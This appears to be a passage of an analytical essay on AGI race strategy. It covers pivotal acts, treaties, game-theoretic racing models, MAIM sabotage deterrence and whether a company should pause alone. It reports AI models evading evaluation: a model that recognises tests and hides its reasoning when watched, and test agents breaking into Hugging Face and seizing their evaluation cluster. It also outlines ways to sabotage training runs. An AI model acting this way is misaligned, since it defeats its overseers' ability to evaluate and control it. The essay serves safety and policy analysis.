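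Melting all GPUs does badly on this test. If takeoff would have been slow, the group would have destroyed equipment that hospitals, scientists and businesses rely on, and given every government a reason to attack it, even though there was still time to negotiate. If its rivals' systems would have been safe, the group would have done the same damage without preventing any harm. If its own AI was misaligned, the attempt could cause human extinction.

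One person in the discussion defended the plan by arguing that anyone who can use AI to melt all GPUs must already be in a fast takeoff, and that if the AI is too weak, the plan cannot go ahead and so cannot do harm. This is partly right, because a group with such an AI knows much more about takeoff than anyone does now. But it would know only that its own AI was very powerful, not that its rivals were about to catch up or that their systems would be misaligned. A weaker AI might also manage part of the job. Destroying a fifth of the world's GPUs could start a war and still leave every serious rival with enough chips to continue.

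Critch's suggestion of showing dangerous capabilities to outsiders does much better. Suppose the company invites officials from several governments to watch its AI do something they thought impossible, and asks them to restrict every developer, including itself. If takeoff turns out to be slow, the company has given up some secrets and perhaps led governments to adopt stricter regulations than necessary, which they can repeal. The main danger is that one of the governments decides to race instead. The company can reduce this risk by choosing carefully what to show and to whom, although it can't take back what the officials have learned.

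Yudkowsky would say that the demonstration fails in the only case that matters, a fast takeoff, because a rival's AI may kill everyone before officials act. This could well happen, and it is the best argument for having a stronger option ready. But it is no reason for the company to skip the demonstration, which takes days or weeks and could bring in people with the authority to do more.

Kosoy's emergency rule falls between these two examples. It would allow sabotage only when a particular lab was about to cause a catastrophe, which would be easier to check than a general forecast about takeoff. If the forecast was wrong and no such lab appeared, the group would keep to the law and the plan would do little harm. But the group itself would decide when a catastrophe was close and when persuasion had failed. Lawyers who object to the "last window of opportunity" test for self-defence similarly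 complain that it lets states judge for themselves when force is needed.

### MIRI's turn to a treaty

MIRI no longer puts its hopes in a single group with an aligned AI. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over alignment research, which it thought was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

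In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international ban on building superintelligence. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. That November, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Coalition members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The researchers thought this would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will did not yet exist.

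MIRI turned to a treaty because it had concluded that nobody was likely to build, in time, the extremely powerful and safe AI that a pivotal act requires. If alignment is as difficult as Yudkowsky originally argued, the first group to get AGI will probably be unable to use it safely, and rushing to carry out a pivotal act would be another way to cause the disaster.

The treaty would also need to be backed by force. In his *Time* article, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, although he has long told individuals to follow rules against violence even when breaking them seems justified. Airstrikes are thus his answer to the question he put to Critch about countries that refuse to take part. Bombing a data centre could start a war, as bombing Yongbyon could have in 1994. But under a treaty, governments would have agreed on the rules beforehand,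 and the country concerned would have had a warning and a chance to comply.

If the fear of a fast takeoff proves wrong, a treaty would delay the benefits of more advanced AI, perhaps for years, and some people would die of diseases that the AI could have cured. Governments could still relax the treaty's limits as they learned more. If a company had instead carried out a pivotal act because of the same fear, it would already have disabled its rivals and alarmed every army in the world, and nobody could undo that.

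## Racing to deploy AGI before a rival

A government or company may think that AGI is still too dangerous to deploy, but plan to deploy it anyway because a rival will otherwise do so first. Game theorists call this preemption. The window for acting first closes when the rival deploys, so its length depends on the rival's decision. Negotiation is impossible when the deadline comes from the takeoff itself, but a government can persuade, pay or threaten a rival, or ask what it intends to do.

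Competition can justify acting early even when waiting would bring useful information, as in Dixit and Pindyck's factory example. But the factory's owner risked only the firm's money, while a badly made AGI could ruin everyone, including the country that lost the race. This shared danger would presumably make both sides more careful.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow the race

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) argues that it would not. Tan, a finance researcher, released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. His model is an option game, which accounts for both the value of waiting and a competitor's moves. Two countries are developing AGI, and the first to deploy it becomes the leader and the other the follower.

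Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each country suffers a loss of D. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero because the leader would dominate the follower economically and militarily. The two countries' average payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

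The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better whenever V is above I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

The leader may still expect to lose by deploying. With S at zero, deployment breaks even only when V reaches (I + (1 − π)D)/π, and this figure rises with D. Between the two thresholds is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a country deploys although it expects the result to be worse than if nobody had deployed. A larger D widens the region because it raises the break-even point and leaves the racing threshold where it was. (Tan's proof subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is correct.)

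Even the break-even point is too low for the two countries combined, because each counts only its own loss. A planner who cared about both would count a loss of 2D and wait until V reached (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. The table gives the three thresholds when the chance of ruin is 10%, deployment costs 1 and the follower gets nothing.

| Loss to each country from ruin (D) | A country races when V is above | Deployment breaks even at | A planner for both would deploy above |
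|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112 | 223 |

A country has even more reason to race if it thinks it is more careful than its rival, because leading then seems to reduce the chance of ruin. This extra incentive, the "saviour premium", grows with D. If D is 1,000 and deployment reduces a country's payoff by 1, a country that believes its system is more than 0.1 percentage points safer than its rival's should race even if AGI is worth nothing to it. Tan compares this to the unilateralist's curse, and notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified competing on grounds of this kind. Two rivals can each sincerely believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right.

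Tan says the model fits 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up AI development while experts were warning of extinction. This is weak support, because both countries would also have sped up if their leaders had not believed the experts. The model also leaves out most of what makes an option valuable. V moves randomly over time in Tan's setup, but he derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting for new information to later work.

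### If the rival might hold back

The loss from ruin, D, cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting if the rival is certain to deploy and would create the same risk. Suppose the prize for deploying first is 10, the chance of ruin is 10%, D is 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. Deploying is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. If the rival will certainly deploy, waiting is worth −0.1 × 1,000 = −100, because the country runs the same risk with no chance of the prize. Deploying is better by 9, and the difference would be the same if D were a million.

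If there is a 10% chance that the rival would also wait, so that nobody deploys, waiting is worth 0.9 × (−100) = −90, which beats deploying by 1. With these numbers, a country should wait if it sees more than a 9% chance that its rival would do the same. If D were 10,000, a 0.9% chance would be enough. A greater catastrophe is therefore a reason to wait, as long as waiting has some chance of preventing it.

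The same change is easy to make in Tan's formula. If h is the chance that the rival holds back when the country waits, then with S at zero the racing threshold becomes

(I + h(1 − π)D)/π

Tan's race is the case where h is 0, and he contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, where h is 1 and a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because he is describing a race that has already begun. He may be right that neither side is likely to stop, but his result holds only if both are almost certain to continue.

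Governments have often been wrong about their rivals. In the late 1950s Americans overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had and worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist. A belief that the rival is certain to race can also be self-fulfilling. In the example, if both countries believe this and so race, with an even chance of finishing first, each can expect −95.5, although both would have got zero by holding back.

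The best reply is that the example understates how bad losing would be. A defeated country may have to live under its rival's rule, and some leaders would think that almost as bad as extinction. Suppose defeat counts as a loss of 500 instead of 0, half as bad as ruin. The country should then wait only if it is at least 83% sure that its rival will hold back. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how bad it would be to lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lose to a rival.

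Waiting can also help when the rival is certain to deploy, if the rival then deploys later and more safely. Tan assumes that systems become safer as research continues, but he compares leading and following at the same moment. In the original example, suppose that when one country stops racing, its rival spends a few more months on testing, and this cuts the chance of ruin from 10% to 9%. Letting the rival win is then worth −90, which is better than deploying first.

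A country can try to find out what its rival would do. Suppose it sees only a 5% chance that the rival would hold back, which is too low to justify waiting. If it could learn the rival's intentions before deciding, it should do so unless the inquiry carried more than a 53% chance of letting a determined rival deploy first. Finding out is so valuable here because being too slow lowers the payoff by 9, while discovering that neither side needs to race raises it by 91. But a rival that intends to deploy has a strong reason to lie, so asking is useful only if the country can check the answer.

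Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that people survive, would not slow the race by itself, because it would persuade leaders that D is larger, but D cancels out. This no longer follows if each side thinks the other might stop. An accident that raised the perceived D from 500 to 1,000 would lower the required chance from 18% to 9%, and a public accident would probably also make each country think the other more likely to stop. Tan's prediction is more plausible if each country thinks it is the safer developer, since the accident would increase the saviour premium.

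### Liability, shared prizes and verification

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to penalize the leader if it deploys unsafe AGI. Because only the leader bears this additional loss, it does not cancel. Setting the loss at 2D raises the racing threshold to the level a planner for both countries would choose.

Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and an extinction would leave no one to collect the money. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. His formula charges the leader only if the system proves unsafe, so it doesn't quite describe this arrangement. Because the forfeit would be certain, it could be smaller. With a 10% chance of ruin, it would have to be 0.2D, a tenth of the amount in his rule. That is still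 an impossible sum if D is the cost of civilisation ending, though a partial deposit would make racing somewhat less attractive.

The second proposal is to share the prize. A windfall clause, for example, is a commitment made in advance to distribute exceptional profits from AI. With S at 50%, a country has nothing to gain by paying to be first. The smallest share that brings the racing threshold up to the planner's is

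S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

For the values of D in the table, this comes to 33%, 48% and 49.8%. As the possible catastrophe grows, the share the leader has to give away approaches half.

A shared prize would also make defeat less frightening, which might do more to slow the race than the money. But a promise to share is hard to believe under Tan's assumptions. If AGI lets the winner dominate every other country, nobody can force the winner to pay. The loser would need protection it could keep after losing, such as joint control of the computers that run the AGI.

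Both remedies also require inspectors who can tell whether a system is safe. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race early on, since a leader who can see that its rival is years behind has time to test its system properly. Near the end, monitoring may make the race more dangerous, because a country that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, more information about a rival's progress can also increase the danger. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a shared prize, so that the country in second place has less to fear.

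### When restraint is in a country's own interest

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, consider an earlier decision than Tan does. In their model, two countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a lower chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, the expected payoff of both countries falls by c.

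Accelerating improves a country's position in the race by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, both countries accelerate even though both would prefer a world in which neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. Mutual restraint is stable only if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose two countries are racing to deploy AGI, and coming first is worth 100 to each while coming second is worth 20. They have equal chances if they move at the same pace, but a careful country has only a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, whatever its rival does, which is worth 16. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if each country expects accelerating to cause it more than 16 in added harm.

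But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so c has no effect on the other's decision, just as D has none in Tan's model. In the example, with c at 160, a country should hold back if it sees more than a 10% chance that its rival will. RAND's result and Tan's are therefore compatible. A large enough danger makes mutual restraint possible, but it gives a country no reason to hold back if it is certain its rival will accelerate.

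*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons against it. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then racing risks a great-power war as well as a loss of control. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes a similar objection to the popular claim that a country must build AGI because others will.

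Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Until AGI arrives, countries earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. If careful development earns more, perhaps because customers trust it more, this can support restraint even when c alone is too low. In the same example with c at 10, if a careful country earns 1 more per round than it would by accelerating, restraint is stable when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but not when the chance is 50%. When people come to believe that AGI is near, these extra earnings count for less, and only a severe shared danger can sustain restraint.

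The model assumes that both governments agree on the size of that danger. They may not, and a country that thinks c is high gains little if its rival thinks c is low. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate as development continues and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

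A moratorium is a stricter form of restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states. Each can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and take every precaution. The paper calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing is in a state's own interest, which depends on whether its rival also pauses. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally advanced states and shows how bad the catastrophe must be in each case, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

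| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning a race is good. A state that agreed, and believed the 15% figure, should therefore pause even if its rival did not. This goes much further than RAND's result because the model, oddly, lets a state that pauses still win. In the first row of the table, it has an 18% chance against a rival that races, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, the harm from catastrophe would cancel out again and no state would pause alone. The formulas therefore fit very careful development better than a real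 halt.

The trailing state is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states follow the same policy, it should pause once a catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, even if its rival races. The trailing state should keep racing until that ratio reaches 3.6, even if the leader has paused. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these ratios "subversion" because the trailing state takes advantage of the leader's caution.

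The paper argues that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful, which would bring a moratorium closer. Much of its evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, opinion polls, the first international AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend can reverse. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven writers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Both facts are reasons to check the 15% figure and the claim about the trend, though neither affects the algebra.

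### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect a voluntary moratorium to work. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject a national crash programme to build superintelligence first, because China would act before the United States finished.

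"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one state lasting dominance or to escape its makers' control. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage and could then secretly damage a training run, for instance by bribing an insider to tamper with the data. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

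Hendrycks and colleagues say the major powers already face mutual threats of sabotage, since data centres are large, easy to find and impossible to defend against hypersonic missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that this may be the default. It adds that the threats alone might persuade countries to police themselves, though actual sabotage could escalate.

Sabotage makes racing less rewarding, because the leader may never finish, and gives a country that waits some chance of preventing ruin. In the example with a prize of 10, suppose the country that waits can disable its rival's project 10% of the time. Even if the rival would never stop voluntarily, the value of waiting again exceeds that of deploying by 1, before subtracting losses from the attack. If sabotage works half the time, it is better than racing as long as losses from the attack and its consequences are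 less than 41. A loss of 41 is equivalent to about a 4% chance of a war as bad as the AI catastrophe.

### The saboteur's window

A country whose nuclear-armed submarines can survive a first strike has time to think, because it can retaliate afterwards and does not have to attack on a suspicion. A country that relies on the threat of sabotage has less time, because the threat is useless once the rival has a superintelligence that can protect itself. It has to act before then, on incomplete evidence.

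Hendrycks and colleagues warn that merely pursuing a decisive breakthrough could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes". As with strikes on reactors, an early strike on an AI project is easier but more likely to hit one that was no threat.

Mistaken sabotage becomes more likely as more states become able to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This makes the threat more credible, but it also creates the conditions for the unilateralist's curse. If five states could sabotage a harmless project, and each independently has a 10% chance of judging it intolerable, the chance that at least one attacks is 41%.

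Several of their proposals would give states more time in which they could still sabotage a rival's project. A state has less reason to sabotage a project today if it knows it could still do so next month. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Moving a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, so rivals would see it happening and might attack before it was finished.

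Other proposals would give states better evidence about each other's AI projects. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and AI inspectors might one day check a project and report only whether it broke the rules. An inspection is a smaller step than an attack and does little harm if the suspicion was wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches, and building data centres far from cities to limit deaths in an attack.

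The critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. But nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable. If the line is vague, one state may cross it by accident, or another may keep deciding it is too early to act.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that for deterrence to work, everyone would have to believe in superintelligence and believe that others would risk war to stop it. North Korea, he notes, built its bomb because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. He also doubts that secret sabotage would achieve much, because developers keep backups, their security will improve, and AI systems will do more of the work and catch more of the errors. Even successful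 sabotage might delay a project by only a few months.

A delay of a few months changes little if both sides keep racing. But it could give them enough time to negotiate an agreement, since the United States and North Korea reached their 1994 agreement after about four months of talks. However, an attack is a poor way to start negotiations, and the victim might respond by hiding its next project better.

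Hendrycks and colleagues favour some forms of cyberattack because training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may not realise that anyone interfered. But an unnoticed attack can only delay a project, not deter anyone from starting another. A government that expects sabotage may also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful question is how to make those threats more stable. If this prediction is right, it is a good answer to critics who find the proposal too dangerous. It is a weaker answer to Mowshowitz, who doubts that states would notice the danger in time or take such a large risk to stop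 it. Delaney reviews the arguments on both sides in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* and thinks supporters still have to establish that countries will forcibly stop their rivals.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that any such plan assumes outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it before it produces an AI smarter than people. Detecting it is already difficult. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could not determine precisely how much progress there had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgment from outside, about a project trying to mislead it, and then decide whether to risk a war.

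## Whether one AI company should stop alone now

A company in such a race can stop even if its rivals don't. In autumn 2026, several people who agree that a takeoff may be near argued in public about whether a careful company should do so now. Some want it to stop immediately, while others want it to keep its lead and use it to pause later, when the danger is greater and its AI can help more with safety research. Both sides fear an irreversible loss. A company that stops may never regain its lead, and one that continues may pass the last point at which it could stop safely without noticing.

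### Alexander's case for saving the lead

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, published *Against SURA* on 31 October. SURA is his name for the strategy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under his definition, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects others to race on. Employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on safety. A country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do. Alexander objects that supporters of SURA have no plan in case the race continues anyway.

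Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and he groups the alternatives under Plan C. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) sets out Plan C in four steps. The careful companies race and widen their lead over the careless ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before the careless companies catch up.

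On Mowshowitz's reading, Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so a large part of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and that humanity survives 90% of the time with one and 60% of the time under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63%, and Plan C accounts for six-sevenths of it. A campaign for stopping alone might double the chance of a global pause, but it would then raise the overall chance of survival only if it lowered the chance under Plan C by less than about four percentage points. It could easily lower it by that much if the most careful people left the leading companies.

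Someone who puts survival under Plan C at 10% should conclude the opposite. For that person, doubling the chance of a global pause adds as much to the overall chance of survival as Plan C does, so the campaign would not lower that chance even if it ruined Plan C completely. Much of the disagreement about SURA is therefore about how likely Plan C is to work.

Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander explained that he puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, and that the risk under a really good Plan C should be a little less than half of that. He had adjusted his general view of the danger rather than estimating what researchers could finish in 6 to 12 months, so the 90% figure does little to resolve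 Habryka's doubt.

### Whether a careful company may join the race

Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may well fail and that Plan C would then matter a great deal, which he calls Alexander's best point. But he doubts that people who call for stopping harm Plan C much. Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped, but a few resignations, or one company slowing down, could help both plans by making the danger harder to ignore. In *The Curve Bends You*, his report on an October conference, Mowshowitz partly credits Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic in September, with alerting the public and Washington to the danger. Coxon left soon after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the company Hugging Face, so it is hard to say how much his example achieved.

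Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. He doesn't think the argument that someone else would otherwise build it is good enough. He doesn't treat this as an absolute rule, and says that at some point the harms and benefits have to count.

Buterin asks what would happen if everyone followed Plan C. He draws on Alexander's earlier essays, which praised "asymmetric" weapons, such as logical debate, because they work better for people who are right. A lead in AI is just as useful to people who are wrong. Buterin therefore thinks Plan C amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic calls to beat China, since both would have the good side build dangerous AI first. He says he has only medium confidence in this argument, but it fits Tan's "saviour premium", under which two rivals can each race because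 each believes it is the safer one.

Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the second might fail, but he doesn't think the better side should surrender if both do. Similarly, he would like every country to give up nuclear weapons but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies keep theirs, and he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil.

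Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeated the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them. In another, someone's employer used to work on AI safety and now builds a doomsday device, arguing that its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

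Pace's and Alexander's analogies partly address different questions. The government in Pace's analogy can stop both militias, so it has no reason to spare the nicer one. That is a good argument for regulating every developer, which Alexander also supports. Alexander's examples concern someone who is already in a contest and can't stop the other side. They are weak in a different way, because a careful company's AI might kill everyone if the company makes a mistake, while Ukraine's army poses no such threat to Ukraine. The company therefore has to consider the danger it adds as well as the danger from its rivals.

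### Early months and late months

Suppose a month of pause is worth 1 if the company takes it now and k if it takes it at the last safe moment, when its AI is most capable. Let m be the chance that the company misses that moment, in which case the saved month is worth nothing. Saving the month is worth k(1 − m) on average, so waiting pays if

m < 1 − 1/k

If a month's pause is worth twice as much late as early, waiting is better than stopping now only while the chance of missing the last safe moment is under 50%. That limit falls to about 33% if a late month is worth one and a half times as much, and rises to 90% if it is worth ten times as much.

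Alexander has reason to think k is large, because he believes researchers can string together partial fixes until AI takes over alignment research, and a more capable AI would then get far more done in a month. In an earlier comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he framed the question as how hard alignment would be for 10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a subjective century. If those copies could do a century of human work in a few weeks, an early month of human research would hardly matter. Late models also resemble the dangerous ones more closely, so researchers could use them to study problems that today's models don't show.

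Mowshowitz rejects the premise because he thinks letting AI do the alignment research would be close to suicidal. Even a well-meaning system, he argues, will make mistakes, and each generation will amplify them. If he is right, k could be below 1, in which case the company would have no reason to save the month even if it were certain to recognise the moment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave a reason to doubt that early months are worth much less than later ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in his September essay he called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He thought an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. If researchers still have that much to learn from current models, they don't need to wait for better ones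 before pausing.

The saved month is also worth less if the company may lose its lead before using it. In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that if a developer built very powerful AI and then delayed deploying it for safety, there is a good chance that somebody would leak or steal the system or the techniques behind it. Suppose the company has a 30% chance of losing its lead, whether through a leak, a theft or a faster rival. With k equal to 2, it can accept at most a 29% chance of missing the moment, down from 50%.

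### Recognising the last safe moment

Plan C requires the company to stop before its own AI becomes too powerful to control, and to finish its safety work before a rival catches up. The company can judge how close its rivals are partly from the products they release, although they may have better models in private. It can judge when to stop only from its own tests and measurements.

A company that plans to stop at its best estimate of the last safe moment will stop too late half the time, if that estimate is equally likely to be early or late. Suppose it expects the moment to come in 12 months, with a normally distributed error, and the value of a month of pause rises steadily from 1 today to 2 a year from now. The table shows the average value of a saved month for different stopping dates, with the standard deviation of the error at two months and then at six.

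| When the company stops | Value if the error is about 2 months | Value if the error is about 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 6 months before the estimated moment | 1.50 | 1.26 |
| 3.5 months before | 1.64 | 1.23 |
| 2 months before | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| At the estimated moment | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Waiting is worthwhile in this example, but the company gains almost nothing by waiting until the estimated moment. It does best to stop about three and a half months early if its estimate is fairly accurate, and five or six months early if it is not. Forecasts of takeoff moved by more than a year between August and November 2026, so the estimate may be off by more than six months. A company that enjoys being ahead will probably also be tempted to estimate a later moment than the evidence suggests.

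The company would also need tests it could trust. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez 2026) describes outside researchers' tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the researchers told it that someone was reading. The researchers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, the agents in the Hugging Face incident took over the computer cluster running their evaluation.

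This record counts heavily against a late pause. Plan C requires a company to stop when its tests show that the next step is dangerous, but near that point the tests will most likely give results nobody can interpret. A company that continues when results are unclear will pass the last safe moment without knowing it, while a rule of stopping whenever they are unclear would probably have required it to stop already.

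Some measurements, such as perplexity, don't depend on a model's behaviour in safety tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that others could use it to pace development. Such a curve could show that progress is speeding up, but it would not by itself show at what level people lose control.

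The speed of progress matters as much as the tests. In the same forum comment, Alexander said he was assuming a slow takeoff, in which improvements as large as a new GPT version arrive every few months for about a year, before any period when they arrive every few days. A company would then have several chances to examine a new model and decide whether to continue. If the large improvements arrive days apart, far more capable models could already exist by the time a two-week test ends. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow soon, so that developers will have to rely on AI to check other AI. That would raise the chance of missing the moment, and Plan C depends on that chance being low.

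### Slowing now in order to stop later

Christiano advises developers to slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it will matter most. Mowshowitz summarizes this as pausing work on better frontier algorithms and focusing on security and alignment until both are ready for the next step. Christiano worries that current risk assessment methods would not detect problems in time. He also worries that weak security would make a pause mid-takeoff very damaging, since thieves could take what the company was trying to hold back.

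This advice can be right even if Alexander is right that late months are worth more. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, a late month is worth twice as much as an early one, and the chance of missing the last safe moment is 40%. Under the simple rule, the company should save its whole lead, which is worth 6 × 2 × 0.6 = 7.2 early months. But if it spends one month now on security and monitoring, and this cuts the chance to 20%, the total is 1 + 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 9. Spending the early month is better than saving it as long as it cuts the chance to below 38%. The simple rule misses this because it assumes that nothing the company does now will affect its ability to stop later.

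Alexander could accept all of that and still want to keep the other five months. It is harder to say how much preparation is enough. Security that would keep out a foreign government's spies may take far longer than a month to build, and a company that waits for it could use up its lead first. Christiano would probably answer that a company without such security does not really have a lead, because others can steal it.

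The AI Futures Project would use more of the lead at the start. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the group on 1 December, Eli Lifland says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He says the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, he thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they can without losing, while the government looks for ways to slow China down.

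This is not quite what Alexander means by SURA, because it includes a plan for failure. The group also disagrees with him about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is far shorter. On this view, it makes little difference whether a company uses its six months for research early or late. It should use them for whatever is most likely to produce an agreement, because only an agreement could provide the remaining years.

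The proposal works better for a country than for a company. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the whole United States paused for talks as long as those with North Korea in 1994, about four months, it would lose between a third and two-thirds of its lead over China. If one company paused alone for that long, its American rivals would probably pass it before the talks ended, and China would have little reason to treat the pause as an offer from the United States.

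### What Anthropic did

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at spotting misuse.

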